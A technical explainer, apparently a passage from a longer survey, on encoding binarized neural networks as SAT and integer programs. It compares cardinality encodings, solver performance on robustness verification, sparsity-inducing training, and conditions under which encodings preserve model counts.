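In order, these conditions ensure that the total never falls, a true literal raises it by one, it doesn't rise without a true literal, and it never rises by more than one at a time. At the boundaries, s(i, 0) is always true and s(0, j) is always false for j ≥ 1. The neuron's output v is s(n, k).

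Here is the counter for "at least 2 of 3" on the input 1, 0, 1:

| After reading | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far |
|---|---|---|
| l₁ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| l₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| l₃ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right entry is v, so the neuron outputs true.

The full grid has n·k variables, which is 5,000 for the neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50. About half of them are unnecessary, because the total can't exceed the number of literals read so far, and a total too low to reach k even if every remaining literal is true can't affect the output. Removing them leaves k(n − k + 1) variables, here 2,550. The encoding then has 4k(n − k + 1) − (n + 1) clauses, here 10,099, each with at most three literals. For a very small neuron, the counter makes the encoding longer. For example, "at least 2 of 3" takes 12 clauses with the counter and 6 without it.

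### Trees, sorting networks and binary addition

A totaliser also counts in unary, but along a tree. It splits the literals into two halves, counts each half in the same way, and merges the results. Suppose that a(i) means "at least i in the left half", b(j) means "at least j in the right half" and r(m) means "at least m overall". The merge needs two kinds of clause:

a(i) ∧ b(j) ⇒ r(i + j)

¬a(i + 1) ∧ ¬b(j + 1) ⇒ ¬r(i + j + 1)

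Each pair (i, j) needs one clause of each kind, so computing the complete count when merging two halves of 50 literals takes 5,200 clauses. A neuron needs only r(50), which takes 101 clauses. The whole tree then has 572 auxiliary variables and 6,145 clauses. Large merges still take many clauses because the number of pairs grows with the square of n.

Cardinality networks replace these merges with sorting. A comparator, defined by six clauses, takes two variables a and b and outputs "a or b" followed by "a and b", which puts a true value ahead of a false one. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators that moves all the true values to the front for any input, so its k-th output is true exactly when at least k inputs are true. A cardinality network saves work by sorting only as many positions as the count requires.

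*Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (Say and Sanner, 2018) uses cardinality networks to encode the neurons of a BNN that has learned how a planning problem changes from one step to the next. The counting limit is the smallest power of two above the threshold. The inputs are padded with constants until their number is a multiple of that limit, and two clauses tie v to the right output. For "at least 50 of 100", the limit is 64 and there are 28 constant inputs. If the threshold exceeds half the inputs, the encoding counts negated literals instead, since, for example, "at least 70 of 100" holds exactly when "at least 31 of the negated literals" does not.

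Say and Sanner's encoding needs O(n log² k) variables and clauses, meaning at most a constant multiple of n log² k for large n. Their earlier encoding needed O(nk) and handled the two directions of the arrow separately. Sinz had published a smaller encoding for cardinality constraints in 2005, so Say and Sanner's description of their new encoding as asymptotically the most compact may be true of the neuron encodings they compare it with, but not of the literature as a whole.

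Sinz's parallel counter encoding adds up the literals in binary. A full adder takes three bits of the same place value and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. The carry bit is true when at least two of the three inputs are true, so it is defined by the same six clauses as the neuron above. The sum bit is the parity of the inputs and takes eight clauses. Each full adder turns three bits into two, so fewer than n adders reduce n literals to a binary number. Counting 100 literals takes 93 full adders and four half adders (which add two bits), and seven more clauses compare the result with 50. This encoding uses 194 auxiliary variables and 1,337 clauses in total, and its size grows only in proportion to n.

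### Size against propagation

SAT solvers spend most of their time on unit propagation, which sets the last literal in a clause to true when all the others are false. An encoding is propagation complete if this step alone finds every input value that the constraint forces. Other encodings still give correct answers, but the solver may have to find some forced values by trial and error.

Binary adders lack the property. Consider a neuron with four inputs and a threshold of 2, and suppose that v is false and l₁ is true. The other three literals must then be false. With a sequential counter, the solver deduces this at once, because l₁ makes the running total at least 1 from the first step on and ¬v keeps it below 2, so no later literal can be true. With adders, ¬v only sets the top two bits of the total to zero. Those bits depend on two carries from lower down. The clauses linking the bits to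 the carries together imply that both carries are zero, but no single clause forces a value, so the solver cannot deduce anything about l₂, l₃ or l₄ at this point.

The table gives sizes for one neuron with a threshold at half its inputs. The cardinality network figures are upper limits, calculated from Batcher's standard complete sorting network with 128 or 1,024 inputs.

| Encoding | Clauses, 50 of 100 | Clauses, 500 of 1,000 | Propagation complete |
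|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary variables | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹⁹ | yes |
| Sequential counter | 10,099 | 1,000,999 | yes |
| Totaliser | 6,145 | about 518,000 | yes |
| Cardinality network | under 8,900 | under 145,000 | yes |
| Binary adders | 1,337 | about 13,900 | no |

Among the encodings that propagate fully, sorting pays off only for large neurons. Adders are smaller at both sizes.

Researchers disagree about how much propagation matters in practice. Say and Sanner call it one of the most important properties of an encoding and prove that theirs has it, for the output as well as the inputs. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, question whether it is essential. They built unsatisfiable formulas in which each of three separate groups of ten variables had to contain a true variable, while at most two variables could be true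 overall. Complete propagation should help with such formulas, yet one of their new encodings, which lacks it, was competitive with every cardinality encoding in PySAT, a widely used toolkit. The sequential counter was the best of the PySAT encodings, and the number of clauses did not reliably predict which encoding was fastest. These exploratory tests used a threshold of 2 and no output variable, so they are weak evidence about a neuron with a threshold of 50. They do suggest trying several encodings rather than choosing one by its propagation or number of clauses alone.

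### How small can an encoding be?

The same paper contains the sharpest known limits on size. They apply to the plain constraint "at most k of n", without an output variable, and most of the new constructions work only when k is small compared with n.

| Threshold | Smallest known encoding | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2n + 2√(2n) + lower-order terms | 2n + 4√n + lower-order terms |
| k grows more slowly than ∛n | 2n + lower-order terms | (k + 1)n for k ≤ 5, 7n for k ≥ 6 |
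| k grows more slowly than n | 4n + lower-order terms | as above |
| k is a fixed fraction of n | about 7n (Sinz, 2005) | no change |

A typical BNN neuron belongs in the last row, where the new methods bring no improvement. The 4n construction, called grid compression, relies on k being small relative to n. It arranges the n inputs in a grid with many columns. If at most k inputs are true, at most k columns contain a true value. The encoding copies those columns into a much narrower grid and counts there. Each column has three permitted destinations, chosen in advance so that any k columns can be copied to different destinations. For each input, one clause marks its column as occupied and three more handle the copying, which gives 4n clauses. Counting adds few more because the second grid is small. When k is n/2, however, nearly every column may contain a true value, so the second grid must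 be about as large as the first and the encoding no longer saves clauses.

The 2n construction uses what the paper calls disjunctive switching, which produces fewer but wider clauses. For each input, one long clause replaces three copying clauses and requires the value to reach at least one permitted destination. The construction then blocks any destination that two occupied columns might share.

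Krapivin and colleagues also prove that any encoding of "at most k of n" needs at least 2(n − k) + √(n − k + 2) clauses, regardless of which auxiliary variables it uses. Unlike the constructions, this bound covers general thresholds (it requires only n ≥ k + 7). It also applies to neurons, because fixing v to false in a neuron's encoding leaves an encoding of "at most k − 1", and fixing it to true leaves one of "at least k". The neuron's encoding can't have fewer clauses than either of these needs. For a neuron that tests "at least 50 of 100", the bound is 110 clauses.

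An upper bound also carries over. Encodings of the two constraints can be combined by adding v to every clause of the first and ¬v to every clause of the second. The value of v then disables the constraint that doesn't apply, but leaves its auxiliary variables free, which matters for model counting. Sinz's encoding takes 7n − 3⌊log₂ n⌋ − 6 clauses per constraint, which is 676 here, or 1,352 for both. The direct calculation with adders takes slightly fewer, 1,337. The smallest possible encoding of this neuron therefore has between 110 and 1,337 clauses, and nobody has closed that gap for thresholds near the middle.

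A companion paper, *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026), considers arbitrary Boolean functions rather than just cardinality constraints. It shows that, with auxiliary variables, any function of n inputs can be encoded in at most a constant times √(2ⁿ) clauses, and that some functions need that many. For 100 inputs, this is on the order of 10¹⁵ clauses, so auxiliary variables don't give every function a small encoding. A neuron has a small encoding because a small circuit computes it, and an old result by Tseitin turns any circuit into an encoding of proportional size. The general bounds show how far a neuron is from the worst case, but they don't give a smaller encoding than the adder.

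The companion paper also explains why its results concern the number of clauses rather than the formula's total length. Solvers track only two literals in each clause during unit propagation, so long clauses slow them relatively little. In interviews published in 2009, experts on practical encodings also regarded the number of clauses as more important than their width. Comparing clause counts makes sense only between encodings of the same problem, since a random formula with hundreds of clauses can be much harder to solve than an industrial one with millions.

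### Sharing counts between neurons

All of these encodings treat each neuron separately, but the neurons of a layer receive the same inputs. If two neurons give the same weights to a group of inputs, they have the same number of matches within that group, so a circuit can count those matches once for both. Exact agreement is rare with real-valued weights, but two neurons with random weights of +1 and −1 would agree on about half their inputs.

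Cheng and colleagues define a factoring as a set I of at least two neurons and a set J of inputs to which those neurons all give the same weights. Counting J once instead of |I| times saves (|I| − 1)·|J| input counts. In their example, three neurons have six inputs each. The first two neurons have the same weights on two inputs, and the last two have the same weights on the other four. Counting each group of inputs once per pair of neurons saves 2 + 4 = 6 of the 18 input counts. No weight may belong to two factorings, because the neuron's total would then include its match twice.

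Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even a single best factoring is NP-hard, by a reduction from the maximum edge biclique problem. That problem starts with a network of links between two groups. The task is to choose a subset of each group so that every member of one subset is linked to every member of the other, with as many links as possible. If neurons are one group, inputs are the other and equal weights are the links, this is the same task as finding the best factoring. Unless SAT has randomised algorithms far faster than any now known, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum either.

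The program therefore uses a greedy search. For each neuron, it tries each weight not yet in use as a starting point and finds the other neurons that share that weight. It then checks which further inputs some or all of those neurons agree on, and keeps the combination with the largest saving. For wide layers, it first divides the weights into smaller regions and searches them in parallel.

Their experiments asked whether any image could give high scores to two classes at once, for example "priority road" and "stop". They ran a SAT solver with 16 threads on a machine with 250 GB of memory and stopped it after 90 minutes. The network with 3 × 100 hidden neurons classifies MNIST digits, and the larger ones classify traffic signs. These are seven of the 13 queries:

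| Hidden neurons | Minimum score for both classes | Such an image exists | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 18% | yes | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| 3 × 100 | 60% | yes | over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| 3 × 100 | 90% | no | 2 min 5 s | 1 min 0 s |
| 3 × 500 | 40% | yes | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| 3 × 500 | 60% | unknown | over 90 min | over 90 min |
| 3 × 500 | 95% | no | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
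| 3 × 1,000 | 40% | yes | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

Sharing cut the time by at least half in most cases, but it made one proof about 30% slower. Its clearest benefit was in memory. All four queries on the largest network failed without sharing but took less than ten minutes each with it. However, all four have a satisfying image, so the experiment includes no proof of safety for a network of that size.

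Sharing can be combined with a better encoding of each neuron if the encoding can merge partial counts, as adders and sorting networks can. In an initial evaluation, Cheng and colleagues tried sorting networks instead of their counting circuits and found no computational benefit.

### From one neuron to a whole network

Even a good encoding has to handle every connection. The largest network that Baluta and colleagues encode has 400 internal neurons but 50,000 connections before the output block. If each neuron's threshold is half its number of inputs, encoding those neurons takes about 700,000 clauses with adders and about 7 million with sequential counters.

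For the largest traffic-sign network, which has 2,352 inputs and three layers of 1,000 neurons, the same calculation gives about 60 million clauses with adders and 7.5 billion with sequential counters. Sharing can reduce these totals. The lower bound applies only to a single neuron, so it doesn't rule out large savings from encoding a layer's neurons together.

Properties that need several copies of the network, such as fairness, multiply the formula's size again. Say and Sanner's planning encoding needs one copy per time step, so a 20-step plan takes 20 copies of every neuron. Some solvers avoid the expansion into clauses by working on the cardinality constraints directly.

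## How do solvers decide whether a bad input exists?

Solvers search for a bad input in two main ways. A SAT solver tries values, and whenever it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the cause. An integer-programming solver calculates an upper limit on how far a wrong class can outscore the right one, then divides the problem into cases until the limit falls to zero or it finds a violation. Both methods are exact if they run to the end. The running time can be a millisecond or more than an hour, and it depends heavily on how the network was trained.

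### Branching, propagation and learning

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which repeats three steps. The solver gives a value to an unassigned variable (branching). It then applies unit propagation until nothing more follows. If a clause has become false, the solver traces which of its choices made it false, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. The search ends when every variable has a value and no clause is false, or when a contradiction arises with no choices left to undo, which proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

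Suppose the query is whether the output y of the three-input network from the earlier sections can be true. The output y is true only if all five hidden neurons are true, so propagation sets v₁ to v₅ to true. Nothing else follows yet, so the solver tries x₃ = false. Now v₁, which needs two true inputs out of three, forces x₁ and x₂ to be true. But v₅ is false for exactly that input, which is a contradiction. The solver's only choice so far was x₃ = false, so it adds the clause (x₃), which rules out four of the eight inputs. If the solver next tries x₁ = false, propagation sets x₂ to true, and the search ends with the input 011, which makes y true.

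For a yes-or-no question, the formula only has to be equisatisfiable with the original problem, meaning that it has a solution exactly when the original has one. Goyal and Dutta note that Tseitin's translation of circuits into clauses gives such a formula. An equisatisfiable formula may have a thousand solutions for one bad input, for example when some auxiliary variables can take either value, but this doesn't change the answer because the solver stops at the first solution. Equisatisfiability guarantees only the yes or no, but BNN encodings also keep the input bits as variables, so the solution contains the bad input.

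### The first results on digits

Narodytska and colleagues tested a BNN with four internal blocks of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. Two extra layers at the front turned each grey pixel into +1 or −1. They trained the network on MNIST and on two harder variants. Its accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST, 71% on rotated digits and 70% on digits with pieces of black-and-white pictures behind them.

The experiments used 200 correctly classified images from each test set, 20 per digit. For each image, the solver checked whether changing every pixel by up to ε brightness levels could make the network misclassify it. The time limit was 300 seconds. To save time, the search first changed only the half of the pixels that most affect the network's answer, and moved on to all pixels only if it found no misclassification. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

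The table shows how many of the 200 queries each method solved, either by finding a violation or by proving that none exists. The SAT column is for the solver Glucose, the integer-programming column for the solver SCIP, and the last column for a method that calls Glucose repeatedly on parts of the formula.

| Images | ε | SAT | Integer programming | Counterexample-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
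| MNIST | 3 | 187 | 148 | 181 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 125 | 197 |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 | 155 | 198 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 170 | 198 |
| Picture background | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
| Picture background | 3 | 107 | 67 | 119 |
| Picture background | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

Integer programming solved the fewest queries in every row. Its average time on MNIST at ε = 1 was 31.5 seconds, against 77.3 for SAT, but these averages exclude the queries each method failed to solve, so a method that solved only the easier queries looks faster than it is.

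On MNIST and the rotated digits, the number of queries solved rises with ε because a larger budget makes violations more common, and finding one settles the query. On the digits with picture backgrounds, the number falls because proofs of robustness become rarer. The SAT method proved the network robust on 138 images at ε = 1, on 20 at ε = 3 and on three at ε = 5, where it left nearly half of the images undecided.

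These budgets are also smaller than they may look, because a threshold reduces each pixel to one bit before the first block. A change of one brightness level can only matter for a pixel already within one level of its threshold.

### Cutting the formula in two

The counterexample-guided method splits the formula after the first block into a generator and a verifier. The generator contains the first block and the limits on the perturbation. The verifier contains the rest of the network and the condition that the predicted class is wrong. The two parts share only the outputs of the first block, which are 200 of more than a million variables.

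The solver first solves the generator alone, which gives a permitted image and its 200 hidden values. It then checks whether the verifier has a solution with those values. If it does, the image is a violation. If it doesn't, the proof usually relies on only some of the 200 values, and no other image that produces those same values can be a violation either. The method adds a clause to the generator that excludes every combination containing them, and repeats. If the proof relies on three values, for example, the clause removes 2¹⁹⁷ combinations. When the generator has no solutions left, the network is robust at the original image.

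Suppose we ask whether the three-input network's output can be true when x₃ is false. The generator might first propose 000, which fails because v₁ is false, so the method adds the clause (v₁). The only remaining candidate is 110, which fails because v₅ is false. Adding (v₅) leaves the generator without solutions, so testing two candidates has ruled out all four inputs in which x₃ is false.

On the queries it solved, this method was faster on average than plain SAT in eight of the table's nine rows. But it solved fewer queries on MNIST, so splitting the formula isn't always an improvement.

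### Neurons inside the solver

Most of the clauses in such a formula do nothing but count. Jia and Rinard avoid them by building the reified cardinality constraint into the solver itself. Their program, MiniSatCS, extends the SAT solver MiniSat. For each neuron it stores the literals and the threshold, and keeps a running tally of how many literals are known to be true and how many false. For a neuron v ⇔ (at least k of n), four rules then replace the clauses:

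- If v is true and n − k literals are false, all the others must be true.
- If v is false and k − 1 literals are true, all the others must be false.
- If k literals are true, v must be true.
- If n − k + 1 literals are false, v must be false.

For the neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, one stored constraint replaces the 10,099 clauses of a sequential counter. When a contradiction involves a neuron, the solver writes out the literals responsible as an ordinary clause, so clause learning works as before. Without auxiliary variables, however, the native method can't learn clauses that refer to partial counts such as "at least 20 of the first 40", which is a disadvantage in principle.

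Jia and Rinard compared solvers on many networks, with 40 test images and a one-hour limit for each. MiniSatCS had the lowest mean solving time in every comparison, by a factor of 1.35 to about 5,100. The largest differences were with ordinary MiniSat working on clauses.

### The pseudo-Boolean objection

Solvers for pseudo-Boolean constraints had handled linear inequalities natively for years, and two such inequalities express a neuron. According to the published meta-review of Jia and Rinard's paper, one reviewer wanted these solvers as the baseline and expected a much smaller speed-up against them. Other reviewers replied that comparing with the methods previously used for BNNs was valid, but that claiming to beat applicable solvers in general would need more thorough benchmarking. The meta-review called for more comparisons and for claims limited to BNNs.

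The published version includes RoundingSat, a leading pseudo-Boolean solver, and its figures partly support the reviewer. MiniSatCS was on average more than ten times as fast in nine of the 12 convolutional test cases with RoundingSat. In the other three, which include both cases where the solvers hit the one-hour limit, it was between 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast. The limit lowers both solvers' averages in those two cases, so the true ratios could be higher. Still, MiniSatCS has its clearest advantage on queries that RoundingSat also answers quickly.

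A later test by a different group found a similar result. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang and colleagues ran each solver on 125 robustness queries with no violation, allowing 500 seconds per query and requiring a proof. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, solved 77 from clauses. RoundingSat solved 123, and the group's own solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which handles neurons directly, solved all 125. The average times were 478, 72 and 16 seconds, counting each timeout as 1,000 seconds. Most of the additional queries were therefore solved by avoiding clauses, and specialised rules for neurons made the search several times faster again.

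CryptoMiniSat-BNN also learns shorter clauses than MiniSatCS. Suppose v is false but 60 of the neuron's literals are true, when 50 would be enough to cause a conflict. MiniSatCS puts all 60 in the learned clause, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN puts in only 50, and the shorter clause rules out more assignments. Yang and colleagues did not compare the two solvers' running times.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

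A zero weight removes a literal from a neuron's constraint, so sparse networks give smaller problems. Before MiniSatCS, Narodytska and co-authors had trained sparse BNNs with ternary quantisation, which sets a weight to zero if its real-valued training copy is close to zero. Jia and Rinard found that on convolutional networks this method makes the large fully connected layers sparse but leaves the convolutional layers dense. Removing convolutional weights would shrink the problem more, because each one appears in many constraints, one for every position of the sliding window.

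Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a separate trainable switch that turns it on or off. The switch lets training remove a weight without also pushing its value towards zero. On a small MNIST network without any training against attacks, the two methods removed similar shares of the weights:

| | Ternary quantisation | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights, whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights in the two convolutional layers | 16%, 40% | 91%, 90% |
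| Test accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |

The mean time fell by a factor of several hundred thousand, while accuracy dropped by a quarter of a percentage point. On a larger network, however, BinMask alone made no difference. The solver timed out on about 70% of the images with either method because the thresholds were still high.

The second technique, cardinality bound decay, penalises high thresholds during training. It writes each neuron as "at most b of n literals are true" and adds a penalty whenever b exceeds 5. A neuron with a low b is easier for the solver because a few true literals settle its output. Its output is also more predictable, since a neuron with b near n/2 would be the hardest to predict if its inputs behaved like coin flips.

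With the strongest penalty, the average b on the large MNIST network fell from 148 to 2.7, and the mean solving time fell from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005. Accuracy on unchanged images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, the same technique reduced this accuracy much more, from 53.9% to 35.2%, although the large network's accuracy under a standard attack rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. Designers therefore can't count on making networks easy to verify without a large loss of accuracy outside simple tasks.

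### How much accuracy survives a proof

Researchers usually summarise such results as verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the solver has proved that no permitted change produces a wrong answer. Jia and Rinard report it for a small network, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, and a large one, with four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. If every position of the sliding window is counted as a neuron, the large network has about 48,000 hidden neurons on MNIST and 62,000 on CIFAR-10, though around nine in ten of its weights are zero. By comparison, the fully connected BNNs that Narodytska, Cheng and their colleagues tested have between 300 and 3,000 hidden neurons.

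The table compares these BNNs with real-valued networks of the same architectures, which an earlier group led by Xiao had trained to be easy to verify. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Small BNN | Large BNN | Small real-valued | Large real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.3% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.4% | 77.6% | 80.7% | 59.6% |
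| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.1% | 30.5% | 45.9% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.9% | 22.6% | 20.3% | 19.8% |

The BNNs have higher verifiable accuracy only where the perturbation budget is large. Their lead over the large real-valued network on MNIST at 0.3 is partly an artefact, because that network's verifier ran out of time on 24% of the images, and these count as unverified. At the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, the BNNs are 11 to 20 points behind. The paper's description of these results as "comparable verifiable accuracy in most cases" is generous.

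The BNN queries took between 0.015 and 0.18 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent building the formula, and none timed out. They ran 338 to 2,441 times faster than queries to the real-valued verifier, although the real-valued times come from the earlier group's paper and so from different hardware.

Exact verification also finds bad inputs that attacks miss. Researchers often estimate robustness with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the error. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, the large BNN withstood PGD on 87.9% of images, but the solver found violations for another ten percentage points. PGD can also rank networks wrongly. Of two small MNIST networks tested at 0.1, the one trained against changes of 0.1 did better under PGD (93.5% vs 91.7%) but had lower verified accuracy (89.3% vs 90.2%) than the one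 trained against changes of 0.3.

A logical encoding also makes it easy to ask more complicated questions. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image unless both agree on its class. An attack then has to make both networks give the same wrong class. At a budget of 0.3, attacks could succeed on 33.6% of images against the small network, 22.4% against the large one and 17.2% against the pair. A query still took about 0.003 seconds.

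### Integer programming and its loose bounds

To verify a network, an integer-programming solver maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one over all permitted images. If the maximum is zero or less, the network is robust at the original image. The solver first lets every 0-or-1 variable take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. The optimum of this relaxation is never below the true maximum, so if it is zero or less, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver sets some variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and repeats the calculation in each. This procedure is called branch and bound.

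The relaxation of a BNN is weak because the big-M inequalities say little about fractional values. For the neuron "at least 50 of 100", with L the sum of the literals, they are

L ≥ 50v and L ≤ 49 + 51v

If 25 literals are true, the real neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any v up to 0.5. If every literal has the value ½, then L = 50 and v can be anything from 1/51 to 1. A layer whose values are all ½ therefore leaves the next layer almost unconstrained, and the bound on the final scores gives little information about the network.

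Kim and Luedtke, in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tested nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and measured the gap between the relaxed optimum and the best solution found. They express this gap as a percentage of the largest score difference that any outputs of the last hidden layer could produce. It averaged 116% on the smallest network and 180% on the largest, which has layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons.

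Earlier formulations solved a separate program for each wrong class, which meant nine programs for digits. One of Kim and Luedtke's two improvements was to add a 0-or-1 variable for each wrong class, so that solving a single program determines both the class and the image. This cut the typical time from 153 to 29 seconds on the smallest network and from 2,852 to 711 seconds on the largest.

The second improvement adds facts about the network that the solver would otherwise have to find by branching. In most of the tests, the budget limits the total change in brightness over all pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Since weights are +1, −1 or 0, a total change of 5 can move a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by at most 5. A neuron whose sum is further than that from its threshold has the same output for every permitted image, so a constant can replace its variable. Some neurons in the next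 layer then have too few free inputs for their output to change, so they can be fixed too, and the same reasoning applies to later layers.

The method then looks for pairs of neurons with a forbidden combination of values, such as two that are never both true. It checks a pair by solving a small integer program for a single layer, with no big-M constraints. The results below are for 445 test queries with a one-hour limit. Times and branch counts are geometric means.

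| Method | Solved | Time | Branches explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| With the tightest description of each neuron | 370 | 259 s | 9,501 |
| With fixed neurons | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
| With fixed neurons and pairs | 431 | 26 s | 7 |

The second row shows the results of an idea from Han and Gómez (2021), who worked out the strongest linear inequalities that hold for a neuron considered by itself. The inequalities didn't help here, probably because even they allow v to range from 1/51 to 1 when every literal is ½. Ruling out such values requires information about which combinations of inputs can occur, and the fixed neurons and pairs supply some of it.

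On the largest network, the solver could prove robustness up to an average budget of 0.64 with nine separate programs, 2.17 with a single program, and 3.88 with both improvements. A budget of 3.88 is roughly equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white. On the smallest network, all the methods reached 7.23.

These results don't show whether integer programming or SAT is now the better method for BNNs. With a limit on the change to each pixel, Kim and Luedtke could prove robustness up to an average of 0.032 on a network with 400 hidden neurons, far less than the 0.3 that Jia and Rinard handled on much larger networks. But Kim and Luedtke used dense networks with ordinary training, without adjusting the weights or thresholds to help the solver. Integer programming is also more flexible in one respect, because it can limit the total change, the largest change or the sum of squared changes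 with little alteration.

When no solver is reliably fastest, a user can run several on the same query and take the first answer. Kovásznai and two co-authors published such a portfolio solver for BNNs in 2021. The case for a portfolio is strongest among general-purpose solvers, whose ranking varied between networks in Jia and Rinard's tests. RoundingSat usually came second to MiniSatCS, but Z3 overtook it on one large MNIST network, and plain MiniSat had a better median time on another network.

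## When does an encoding preserve the number of solutions?

An encoding preserves the number of solutions if every solution of the original problem extends to exactly one setting of the auxiliary variables. If some solutions extend in several ways, a plain model count is too high, but a counter can still get the right number by counting only distinct assignments to the original variables. Satisfiability does not depend on whether a solution extends in one way or several, so many encodings designed for SAT solvers overcount.

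### A comparator with one free output

In the altered network f₂ from the earlier sections, the first hidden neuron tests x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, which means "x₁ and x₃". Only one setting of these two inputs passes the test. Baluta and colleagues use this constraint to show how a count goes wrong. They encode it with a comparator that has only three of the usual six clauses. Its outputs are meant to be y₁ ("x₁ or x₃") and y₂ ("x₁ and x₃"):

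(x₁ ∨ ¬y₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬y₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y₁)

These clauses force an output to be false when too few inputs are true, but nothing forces an output to be true. The encoder imposes the constraint by adding the clause (y₂), which forces both inputs to be true. The third clause is then satisfied whether y₁ is true or false, so the formula has two solutions instead of one. Counting only the distinct settings of x₁ and x₃ gives 1 again. Adding the three missing clauses, (¬x₁ ∨ y₁), (¬x₃ ∨ y₁) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y₂), also gives a count of 1, because y₁ must then be true.

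The error can be much larger than a factor of two. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, listed every solution of several encodings of "at most 4 of 10", a constraint that 386 settings of the inputs satisfy:

| Encoding | Solutions with one-way clauses | With all of Wynn's extra clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential counter | 10,371 | 386 |
| Totaliser | 8,474 | 1,645 |
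| Sorting network | 1,115,475 | 386 |

No fixed factor can correct these totals, because the overcount varies with the setting of the inputs. When exactly four inputs are true, the one-way sequential counter has a single solution. Its 24 auxiliary variables form four rows of six. When all ten inputs are false, each row can switch from false to true at any point or stay false, which gives 7⁴ = 2,401 solutions for that one setting. The totaliser still overcounts with the extra clauses because Wynn leaves out every clause that would restrict an input, so the auxiliary variables next to the inputs can be true even when the inputs do not require it.

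Wynn tested whether the surplus solutions slow down a SAT solver. On a range of combinatorial problems, removing them had "remarkably little effect" on the solving time, even when it roughly doubled the number of clauses. Leaving out half the clauses therefore saves little time in SAT solving, and it can make a model count wrong.

### Equisatisfiable, equicardinal and parsimonious

Let φ be the original constraint and ψ its encoding, which has the variables of φ and perhaps some auxiliary ones. Three conditions on ψ matter here:

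- ψ is equisatisfiable if it has a solution exactly when φ has one.
- ψ is equicardinal if every solution of φ extends to at least one solution of ψ, and every solution of ψ gives a solution of φ once the auxiliary variables are dropped.
- ψ is parsimonious if it has the same total number of solutions as φ, auxiliary variables included.

Three encodings of "x₁ and x₃" show the difference:

| Encoding | Solutions over all variables | Solutions over x₁ and x₃ | Strongest condition it meets |
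|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁) alone | 2 | 2 | equisatisfiable |
| One-way comparator and (y₂) | 2 | 1 | equicardinal |
| Two-way comparator and (y₂) | 1 | 1 | parsimonious |

Every equicardinal encoding is equisatisfiable, but it may not be parsimonious, because having the same number of solutions doesn't guarantee having the right ones. The formula x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ also has one solution, but it is the wrong one. In practice, people use "parsimonious" for encodings that are also equicardinal. Each original solution then extends in exactly one way, which makes parsimony the strongest of the three conditions.

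Baluta and colleagues called the middle condition "equi-witnessable" in their June 2019 preprint and renamed it "equicardinal" in the version published that November, without changing the definition. The older name arguably fits better, since the definition requires the same solutions ("witnesses"), not just the same number of them.

Writers use these terms loosely. For example, Baluta and colleagues call Tseitin's translation of circuits into clauses equisatisfiable and, a few paragraphs later, equicardinal. Both descriptions are correct, and the translation is also parsimonious if the clauses define each gate's output in both directions.

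The word "parsimonious" comes from complexity theory, where it describes a reduction that preserves the number of solutions. Baluta and colleagues use such a reduction to prove that counting for BNNs is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any propositional formula. Like Goyal and Dutta, they build the network from "or" and "and" neurons, but they give every literal in every clause its own input, so the reduction would not preserve the count. For example, the formula (x) ∧ (¬x) has no solutions, but a network with a separate input for each clause accepts one of the four possible input combinations. The proof works if all the clauses containing a variable share one input for it.

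### Counting over chosen variables

A projected count is the number of different settings of a chosen set of variables that can be extended to a solution. According to *Projected Model Counting* (2015), a plain count is wrong and a projected count is necessary if the original variables don't determine the values of (functionally define) the variables the encoding adds.

In theory, projected counting is harder than plain counting. To check one candidate in a projected count, a program has to decide whether any values of the remaining variables complete the solution, which is a SAT problem, whereas in a plain count it only has to evaluate the formula. *Projected Model Counting* places the task in the class #P^NP, which allows for this extra step. With a correct BNN encoding, however, checking a single input is easy, because running the network gives the answer.

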